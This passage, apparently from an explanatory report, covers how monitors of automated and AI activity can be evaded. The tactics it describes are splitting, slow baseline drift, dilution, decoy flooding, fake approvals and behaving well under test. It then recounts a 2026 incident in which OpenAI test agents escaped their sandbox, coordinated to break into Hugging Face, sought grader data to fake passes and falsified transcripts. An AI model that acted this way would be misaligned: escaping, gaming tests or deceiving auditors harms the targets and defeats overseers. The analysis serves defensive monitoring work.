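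A threshold that suits one volume of activity may not suit another. If the bank's agents doubled their work to 2,000,000 actions a day, with the same share of harmful ones, the higher threshold would produce about 920 alerts for the same ten reviewers. The reviewers would have to leave half of them unread, rush, or ask for a higher threshold. A company can require a review whenever volume or staffing changes by more than a set amount, and before it launches a new product. The review should also cover how many staff a change would require. When TD compared its old system with a replacement that covered far more transactions, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. FinCEN says TD took no steps to close the gaps until a regulator found out about them.

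## How activity escapes a monitor that is running

A monitor can observe every action, have a sensible threshold and enough reviewers, and still miss harm. Most monitors compare one item at a time, such as a payment, a message or a day's total, with a standard. Harmful activity can pass because each item is small, or because the standard has shifted along with the activity. This can be deliberate or accidental, and the countermeasures are largely the same for both.

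### Splitting

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $45,000 could try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 a day for five days. This is an offence called structuring, even if the money was honestly earned. Banks must also add up the cash they know one person has deposited on the same business day, so three deposits of $4,000 at three branches count as one of $12,000.

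Adding up each day's deposits removes the benefit of splitting them within a day. The offence also covers splitting over longer periods, because it depends on the purpose of the deposits rather than their size. But an investigator can show that purpose only by looking at the deposits together, so the bank needs records that link them.

People who misuse AI split up their work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided each operation into technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients'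 defences.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says that its "sustained nature" eventually led to the detection. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying victims. The pace of the work also pointed to automation, because at its peak the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which people could not have done by hand. The company has since improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and begun work on earlier detection and on ways to investigate distributed operations.

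The case supports the idea that a total across requests can reveal what single requests do not. The report does not include the campaign's start date, the number of accounts it used or the measurement that triggered the detection, so outsiders can't calculate the detection lag or tell whether Anthropic would have noticed a slower campaign.

Other misuse involves far more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation traffic with other requests, and replaced each account that the company banned.

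### Adding up by person, goal and period

The countermeasure is to combine related activity before judging it. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the basic version, in which a provider keeps a record of each user's requests and blocks the user once the combined evidence points to misuse. Three later studies combine different things.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) includes 582 simulated conversations in which a user reaches a harmful goal through three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. The paper compares a monitor that reads only the agent's latest message with one that reads the whole conversation so far.

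*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that combines evidence from all of a user's sessions. Experts list the components that a harmful project would need. A language model then marks each component that the AI system has produced for that user, and the monitor raises an alert when the marked components reach a set share of the list. For example, a bank employee might ask an agent for a customer's date of birth on Monday, her address on Tuesday and her account number on Thursday. Each request could be routine, but the list would show that one employee now had most of what identity theft requires.

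*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines evidence from requests with the same goal, even when they come from different accounts. The monitor scores each request and groups it with similar ones. When a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together. About 99% of requests incur almost no extra delay.

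| What the monitor adds up | Study | Caught without adding up | Caught with it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Pramod and colleagues | 78% | 96% | Up to 10% of harmless conversations |
| One user's sessions | Isak and Dressman | 45% | 75% | Under 5% of alerts |
| Similar requests from many accounts | Brown and colleagues | 55% | 66% | 1.47% of harmless conversations |

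Adding up helped in every study, but the rows aren't comparable because the attacks and the tolerance for false alarms differ. Few organisations could review 10% of their harmless conversations. Isak and Dressman used a balanced set of harmful and harmless cases, so a much larger share of alerts would be false in ordinary traffic, where misuse is rare. Brown and colleagues used 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, still far from a typical base rate. They report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

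A monitor can also flag a harmful conversation at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues marked the part of each conversation between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. On the split-up tasks, even the best monitor raised its first alert within that period only half the time. Most of the other alerts came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. A reviewer who opened such an alert might find nothing wrong and close it, so it would be safer to keep the case open and add later activity to it. One model wrote all these conversations and language models marked where the harm began, so the timing results are less certain than they appear in the table.

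Adding up requests by person fails if one person uses many unlinked accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated distillation campaigns that each used a group of 50 such accounts, and tested whether a provider could find the group from its requests alone. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught essentially none of the campaigns. Monitors that looked for accounts with unusually similar interests caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

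However, the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The detectors also raised alarms when a customer ran an ordinary performance test of the model from ten accounts. Similar requests can therefore justify a closer look but not a ban.

A total also misses activity spread over a longer period than it covers, as when a daily total misses activity spread over a week. An organisation can run totals for several periods if it keeps its records long enough. A provider that deletes every request immediately, as under the zero-retention terms described earlier, has no records to total.

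### A baseline that moves with the activity

Many monitors compare today's activity with the recent past, which saves staff from resetting the threshold as a business grows. Take an alert that fires when activity is more than 20% above the mean of the previous seven days. If activity grows by 2% a day, the ratio of each day's activity to that mean settles at

$$\frac{7}{\sum_{k=1}^{7} 1.02^{-k}} \approx 1.08.$$

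The alert never fires, because the mean rises as fast as the activity.

| Day | Activity | Mean of previous seven days | Above that mean | Above the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 113 | 8% | 22% |
| 50 | 269 | 249 | 8% | 169% |
| 100 | 724 | 670 | 8% | 624% |

A monitor that compared each day's level with the fixed starting level of 100 would fire on day ten, while the seven-day rule would still not have fired when the level reached seven times that.

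A longer window helps only up to a point. With a 28-day mean, the same alert would fire on day 12. But it would never fire if activity grew by 1.2% a day, even though activity would more than triple in 100 days. Before adopting a rule, staff can calculate how much steady growth it would miss.

Khilar found the same weakness in more elaborate monitors. His detectors set their thresholds from past weeks, and he tested what happened when a campaign grew slowly during those weeks. Detection fell from 98% of weeks to 32% for the most robust detector, from 80% to 2% for another and from 89% to zero for a third. A threshold that only 1% of past weeks exceeded depends on the most extreme weeks, so once campaign weeks made up more than 1% of the history, the threshold depended on them.

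Khilar calls this a boiling-frog attack and cites a 2009 paper by Rubinstein and colleagues, who studied how gradual changes in network traffic could corrupt the data used to teach an anomaly detector what was normal. Khilar's single-author preprint used public chat records instead of a provider's own traffic, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The same mechanism can operate without an attacker. If a faulty agent made slightly more unnecessary payments each day, a moving baseline would shift to include them too.

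Khilar advises providers to keep frozen copies of their reference data alongside the moving ones and check how far their thresholds have drifted. However, a frozen reference will eventually trigger alerts on legitimate growth. Someone then has to decide whether to reset it and should record the reason, as with any other threshold change.

### Cumulative-sum tests

A fixed reference still misses a small but lasting change. If activity rose by 10% and stayed there, an alert set at 20% would never fire. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum test, which adds up small excesses from one day to the next:

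$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the activity on day $t$, $\mu$ is the reference level and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't fall below it, so months of low activity don't offset a later rise. The monitor raises an alert when $S_t$ exceeds a chosen limit $h$.

With a reference of 100, an allowance of 5 and a limit of 50, a lasting rise to 110 adds 5 to the running sum each day and triggers the alert on day 11. Growth of 2% a day triggers it on day 9. A single busy day of 130 adds only 25, and the sum falls back to zero over the following ordinary days.

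A smaller allowance or limit catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms, so staff should test values for both on past data. They also need to keep $\mu$ fixed between reviews, because if it followed the recent mean, the test would have the same weakness as the seven-day rule.

Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. In Khilar's later test weeks, detectors with a nominal 1% chance of a false alarm each week raised at least one within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs that had no campaign. He therefore recommends a sequential test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. For one detector, this delayed the typical alert on a simple campaign from the first week to the third. That delay may be acceptable for distillation, which takes months, but it would be far too long for a break-in.

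### Disguised content

A harmful request can sound harmless, as when GTG-1002 claimed to be doing defensive testing. A monitor that checks wording can miss such requests, so it should check what the system does.

Pramod and colleagues tested how the question put to a monitor affects its detection of prompt injections, in which a document or a tool's reply contains hidden instructions for the agent. A monitor that read the whole conversation and rated the intent of the tasks scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it was given the same text but asked about the agent's current action, it scored 0.985. On split-up tasks, changing the question made almost no difference. Isak and Dressman apply a similar principle by giving their monitor only the AI system's output, so a user's cover story never reaches it.

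Ordinary requests can also hide a campaign. When half the requests in Khilar's simulated campaigns were ordinary, a detector that had caught 86% of undiluted campaigns caught none. Another detector, which ignored how unusual each account was and checked only whether the accounts' unusual requests leaned towards the same subjects, still caught the diluted campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks.

### Flooding reviewers

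Someone can hide a real alert by setting off many false ones. If someone added 4,600 decoys to the bank's queue at the higher threshold, and its ten reviewers picked alerts at random, they would see about six of the day's 60 real alerts.

Decoys may be easy to produce. Pramod and colleagues found that, with most of the models tested, even monitors focused on actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had immediately refused the harmful request. An organisation could put refused requests in a separate queue but still count them by person, since repeated attempts may matter.

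It can also merge near-identical alerts into one case and raise a separate alert when alerts suddenly surge. The merged case must still accept new evidence, whereas U.S. Bank blocked further alerts on some accounts for 90 days.

Automated monitors with limited memory have the same problem. Isak and Dressman tested one that kept only a user's 20 most suspicious messages. When they repeated the messages from one session 25 times, the share of attacks it caught fell from 59% to 43%. Their own monitor fell less, from 73% to 66%, because repeating a component it has already marked as present changes nothing. The results varied at lower levels of repetition, so they are better evidence that the monitors differ in robustness than of how much they differ.

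### Text that misleads a checker

A language model acting as a monitor reads text that the monitored party may have written. That text could include a false statement that someone has already approved the action.

Brown and colleagues had six testers attack successive versions of their monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. In 644 sessions, the testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with material such as fake approvals. The monitor caught 528 of these sessions (82%), which is a good result against well-informed testers, but it missed the other 116, and a determined attacker can try more than once.

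A safer design uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to verify each approval by looking it up in storage that the agent cannot modify. The checker can then treat any approval mentioned only in the conversation as unproven. This protects only approvals, so a falsified transcript or a forged record of where information came from could still mislead the checker.

### Systems that behave differently when observed

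Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour among the challenges for monitoring. They also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in real use.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the test results will understate the problem:

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-s) \times \text{true rate},$$

where $s$ is the share of tests that the model recognises. A model that breaks a rule in 2% of real runs and recognises 80% of tests would break it in only 0.4% of tests. More tests of the same kind would measure that 0.4% more precisely without bringing it any closer to 2%.

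The countermeasure is to make observation hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Testers can build tests from real tasks, with realistic files and tools, and an organisation can monitor live runs without mentioning this in the model's input. It can then compare the model's behaviour on similar tasks in tests and in live use. A difference would show that the test results are a poor guide to real use, but it wouldn't prove deception, because live tasks may be longer or messier.

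### Secret thresholds and known rules

People also adapt to rules they know. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues formalised this in *Strategic Classification* (2016), which treats a decision rule as a game. The organisation announces a rule, and people then change how they appear to it if the benefit exceeds the cost. In a simple version, a person with features $x$ chooses new features $x'$ to maximise

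$$b\,f(x') - c(x,x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 if the rule gives the outcome the person wants and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the value of that outcome and $c$ is the cost of the change.

Suppose applicants for the bank's loans can easily add 15 points to their credit scores without becoming any likelier to repay. If the bank announces its minimum of 620, applicants who start at 605 can pass. The bank could require 635 to offset this, but it would then refuse an applicant with 625 who didn't know how to raise her score, even though she meets the bank's actual standard. It would do better to rely on facts that are hard to fake, such as whether an applicant has paid off a debt, which also raises her score but makes her a safer borrower.

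The same reasoning supports adding up activity by person. Someone can split one transfer into ten with little more than a delay, but acquiring ten convincing identities is much harder.

Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder to adapt to, but people can still learn roughly where it is from what an organisation blocks. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to avoid suspicion or contest a mistake, and it can protect the organisation from scrutiny. U.S. Bank's alert quotas lasted for years partly because outsiders didn't know about them.

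How much an organisation discloses about a threshold should depend on what happens when someone crosses it. If crossing it leads directly to a refusal or a ban, the person affected has a strong claim to know the rule. If it only prompts a review, the organisation can reasonably keep the number from the people it monitors, provided it publishes what conduct it forbids and shows the number to a regulator or independent auditor. Another option is to make the threshold public and punish deliberate attempts to stay below it, as the law on structuring does with its $10,000 threshold.

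Random review remains useful even if everyone knows about it. If a bank reviews a random 5% of transfers below its threshold, someone who splits one transfer into 20 has a 64% chance of having at least one reviewed. The reviewer would need to look at the customer's other recent transfers, because the selected one would probably look ordinary.

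## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The attack prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old transcripts, where they found the break-ins described earlier. The attack is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a small group of outside researchers all published accounts of it.

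The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory, and they learned to leave messages for one another there. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on this improvised message board were among those 198.

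OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the attacking agents seem to have been looking for information about how ExploitGym was scored, so that they could fake a pass. The attackers ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

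### Seven weeks of warnings

| Date (UTC) | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | Around then, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the run continue |
| 4 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic | OpenAI's responders, after an alert on 5 July |
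| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board | Apparently nobody |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags an attack on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's responders |
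| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its agents attacked Hugging Face | Both companies |

The accounts give different start dates because they count from different events. OpenAI's account begins on 8 July, when its agents regained internet access. The security company Elastic dates the activity to roughly 9 to 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. It also notes that Hugging Face corrected its own wording to make clear that the whole recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, while the activity inside its infrastructure lasted only about two and a half. An investigator who searched records from 11 July onwards would miss the preparation, including the agents' discovery of working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July.

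### Alerts that did not stop the tests

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

OpenAI's report does not explain this advice. The staff may have expected a hacking test to set off security alerts, which would make almost any alert from ExploitGym easy to dismiss. A decision record would show what evidence they had, whether they considered a pause and who had the authority to order one. OpenAI may have such a record, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the company's handling of the incident. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct the reasoning of many of the agents in July better than this human decision.

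The failure on 4 July was harder to dismiss. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and withdrew a credential the agents had shared. These repairs closed the route the agents had used but did not stop the agents from looking for another. The first transcripts the investigators received begin at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had regained internet access.

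OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or what the communication between agents meant. Yet its on-call staff had identified a board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using one in May. The monitoring had worked, but its findings had not reached the leaders who could have acted on them. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

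The agents did not raise the alarm. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents tried to. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

### Why Hugging Face stopped the attack first

Hugging Face could contain the attack by detecting the intruder and shutting it out, without knowing who it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It recognised the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system, but Jurnalul's *Premieră nedorită*, a Romanian press report, notes that the company had not identified the model at that stage.

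It was harder to work out who was responsible because the agents had gone through intermediaries, including public web services and another organisation's cloud sandbox. Records of incoming connections could therefore point to an intermediary instead of OpenAI.

OpenAI had the transcripts, in which agents openly discussed the attack, but it was not monitoring them for such discussions. It had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work rather than research runs. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

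OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face break-in while investigating a separate alert. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in, but its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory had come up in its own investigation. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face had noticed that address.

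OpenAI's detection lag was about nine days, counted from the agents' entry into Hugging Face on 11 July. That is much shorter than in the Medicare case, but it might have been longer if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone. OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents, though a reader of the company's first public statement could easily think that both companies noticed at about the same time. As Jurnalul summarises it, the statement said that OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity while Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack.

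### How complete the evidence is

The evidence comes from both the source and the target of the attack. Hugging Face used a language model to help reconstruct the timeline of the intruder's actions. Its daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, which it groups into about 6,280 clusters. The true number could be higher, since this counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered.

OpenAI supplied the other records. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The board contained about 1.2 million entries that matched the agents' convention for messages, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files from the period they studied.

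That total is correct, but the message count in the text of their report is too low. It gives about 63,000 messages, not counting files, which leaves out 3,115 automated logs and 3,810 messages that coordinated work. The categories in the report's table add up to 70,288 for 7 to 13 July. Adding the 5,161 files they identified brings the total to 75,449.

OpenAI estimates that the board holds at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but Wijk and colleagues did not check this estimate carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services.

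The investigators estimated how much was missing from the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more. The rows of their results table add up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts end early, and others lost material when a sandbox reset. Because the sample is small, finding 93 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%.

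These percentages describe only activity on the board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. An agent that broke the rules on its own could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample used to check them.

Estimates from earlier in the investigation were far lower, because the investigators then had only about 285 transcripts. They could trace three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to that set. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It also traced 25% of about 300 such messages, which led to an estimate of roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. If the inquiry had ended there, it would have rested on less than half of the relevant activity. Until they received the larger set, the investigators did not know that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

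Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI told them that switching to a new copy of Artifactory had erased the board, but it wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old copy's storage. OpenAI may therefore still be able to recover the earlier messages.

The investigators also could not establish why a large number of agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. All 11 agents that they classed as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. An outside process probably ended the runs, but the investigators had no record of what it was. The attack was already losing momentum when Hugging Face shut it down the next day, so whatever stopped those agents may have helped to end it.

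### Actions without times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators could therefore see what each agent did but could not reliably tell which of two agents had acted first.

They solved most of this problem by looking for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example in the reply from a website. (Agents often saw it because they had internet access that they were not supposed to have.) If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at step $a$ and $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimated time of a step $i$ between them is

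$$t_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a).$$

If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, the formula puts step 120 at 14:10. But it assumes that every step takes equally long. If one early command ran for 20 minutes, step 120 actually happened at about 14:23.

To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, while the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and it barely measures accuracy in long stretches without any. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

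This is accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face within hours of the first successful intrusion, but not always to show which of two agents gave the other an idea. OpenAI's report gives the time of dozens of events to the minute, so the company evidently had exact times for some of the activity.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain falsified tool calls, meaning commands that never ran or results that the commands did not produce. In one example, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents hoped to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts for evidence of cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such scorer.

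All the falsified calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher than 96, because their automated search missed some known cases. They also looked for subtler falsification and found none, although a successful forgery would be hard to spot. However, the steps an agent took to set up the deception remained visible in its transcript.

OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. The report does not explain the discrepancy, but the graders and monitors may have read different logs from the ones the investigators received, or OpenAI's review may have missed these cases.

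The falsified calls are more worrying for an auditor than the missing portions, because a transcript that ends early gives a reader some reason to suspect a gap, while the transcripts with falsified calls looked complete. The agents had interfered with the part of the system that ran their commands and reported the results, so even a log that nobody could alter afterwards would have preserved the false result. To check that result, an auditor needs a second record from a component that the agent does not control, such as the machine that received the command.

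Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or change messages on the message board, but never saw them succeed. They could not rule out changes, however, because OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to Artifactory.

### An inquiry on OpenAI's premises

Soon after the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called on OpenAI to release complete records so that independent researchers could investigate. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that OpenAI responded by promising a technical report. Three researchers later spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, which was more limited than what Delangue had asked for.

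One can reasonably object that this inquiry was not independent. OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the agreed questions left out how it had responded to the alerts, whether its safeguards worked and what it planned to change. OpenAI supplied the data, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves or question the main model. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing.

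The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They found no case of it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

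Even so, the visits produced findings that others can check. Hugging Face's records independently support the dates of the break-in and the cut-off. OpenAI repeated the message tracing on a larger sample. Readers can add up the published tables, and the two discrepancies above do not change the main conclusions. The investigators also reported that agents had altered transcripts, a finding OpenAI had little reason to welcome. These are reasons to treat their account of the agents' behaviour as serious evidence. However, they did not examine OpenAI's management of the incident, and outsiders cannot check the classifications without the transcripts.

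### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have worked

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Like Anthropic, it had left them off to measure what the models could do without them. The evidence for OpenAI's claim varies by safeguard.

The first is a set of classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI says that these would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work, which is credible because the test requires models to exploit security flaws. In practice, the classifiers would have prevented the incident by blocking the test itself. Because they would have flagged both the permitted work and the escape, staff could not have used the flags to tell that an escape was under way.

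The second is the combination of harness and instructions that OpenAI uses in its coding product. In preliminary experiments after the incident, this combination reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by up to a factor of 100. This shows that the models would have misbehaved less often, but not that anyone would have detected the remaining misbehavior.

The third is a reviewing model that checks risky actions before they run. OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the incident, which makes this the closest to a real test of detection. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions. In the product, the reviewer either blocks an action or asks the user to confirm it, but in an unattended test there is no user to confirm actions.

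OpenAI also says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it introduced after the attack would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company developed the monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so detecting that incident is weak evidence that it would detect the next one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had responded better than they did to the one on 27 June, which gave them two weeks to act.

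OpenAI had a sound reason to remove safeguards that change what a model does. If a classifier blocks half of a model's attempts, the test will understate the model's ability. But that reason does not justify running the test without a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts staff, because OpenAI could have used one to watch for an escape without affecting the score.

### What OpenAI promised to change

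OpenAI set out its remedies on 26 August in the technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The technical report describes some of the monitoring changes as done and others as goals.

| Change | Status in the technical report |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of training, tests and internal coding | In place for frontier models; OpenAI aims to cover every run in which a model has tools |
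| Notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity | A goal |
| Pausing a run if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Expected of staff |
| Ending a test automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| A company-wide tool for stopping tests | In development |
| Rules on which events staff must escalate and who can order a pause | In development |

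The rule on pausing is probably the most important because it changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless staff can show it is a false alarm.

The events of 19 July show how much time this could save. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. If staff had received the alert within 30 minutes and taken another 30 to assess it, they would have paused the run by 13:03. This assumes they would have rated the alert as severe, and the rules for rating alerts were among the unfinished items.

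There is some evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promises, since its search of old transcripts had already found the Medicare intrusion before the report appeared. The only evidence for the new monitors is OpenAI's own description, because Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine the remedies. The technical report does not give the share of tool-using runs that the monitors cover, or how long staff have taken to pause a run after a severe alert. If OpenAI published both figures regularly, outsiders could judge whether it has kept its promises.

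## Tracing the steps of an agent's work

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to search the agents' transcripts to find out which action had produced a given message. A record connecting each message to its action would have made the search unnecessary.

Such connections make up a piece of information's provenance, its recorded origin and the steps it passed through. If a harness records them throughout a run, an investigator can trace the result back to its sources.

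### A run drawn as a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. In a provenance graph, some nodes are items with content, such as documents, messages and tool outputs. Others are events, such as tool calls, each with an actor and a time. Every link has a type that describes how its two nodes are related.

Ordinary logs often record a tool call and its reply in one entry. Wang and colleagues record the call as an event and the reply as an item, so an auditor can check separately whether the agent should have made the call and whether the reply was correct.

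For the declined loan, a small graph might have these nodes:

- **Items:** the payslip (which belongs to another applicant), the income figure, the credit score of 612, the minimum score of 620, and the refusal.
- **Events:** the second agent's income check, the query to the credit bureau, and the first agent's decision.

| From | Link | To | How the bank knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income check | used | Payslip | The harness recorded it |
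| Income check | produced | Income figure | The harness recorded it |
| Bureau query | produced | Score of 612 | The harness recorded it |
| Decision | used | Income figure, score and minimum | The harness recorded it |
| Decision | produced | Refusal | The harness recorded it |
| Score and minimum | support | Refusal | Someone compared them with the bank's rule |
| Income figure | influenced | Refusal | Someone inferred it from further tests |

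The harness can record the first five links because its own code passes the information along. "Used" here means only that the harness put the income figure in the model's input, because the harness can't record whether the model relied on it. The graph also doesn't link two events just because one followed the other, so if the agent fetched another applicant's score a second before the refusal, the graph would not connect them.

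### Support and influence

The score and the minimum support the refusal, because the bank refuses anyone who scores below 620. The income figure is someone else's, so it can't support the refusal, but it may still have influenced the agent. An auditor who followed only the support links would conclude that the refusal was sound and might never open the payslip. Following only the influence links would lead the auditor to the payslip, but they might then wrongly conclude that the applicant should have got the loan.

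Wang and colleagues therefore treat the support links as one view of a larger graph. Two runs can have the same support links even though the agent worked differently in each, so these links alone are not enough to reconstruct a run.

They also grade links by their origin. The most dependable links are those the harness records as it runs. Others are inferences that a person or a model makes later. The weakest are the agent's own claims, such as a citation in its answer, because an agent can cite a document it never used or fail to cite one it did.

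A bank that paid for more detailed logging would still not learn whether the income figure changed the decision, because no log contains the decision the agent would have made without that figure. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step, then spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun the agent with something changed and on a fixed procedure for people to judge support. This seems right, though reruns have the limits described earlier.

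They collected the survey's 71 works by starting from 15 well-known ones and following citations. The survey identifies three gaps:

1. Few systems combine detailed links with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions.
2. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the whole chain from source to result.
3. Few works report any protection of the records against later changes.

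The survey used no independent second coder to select and classify its 71 works, and it did not count the works it rejected. The gaps it finds therefore describe this collection rather than the whole field. Seventeen of the works are preprints that had not been formally reviewed, concentrated in the areas where the survey finds its sharpest gaps. The finding about few uses is less certain than the one about benchmarks because it relies partly on a table that lists only each system's main use, which would make any system look narrow.

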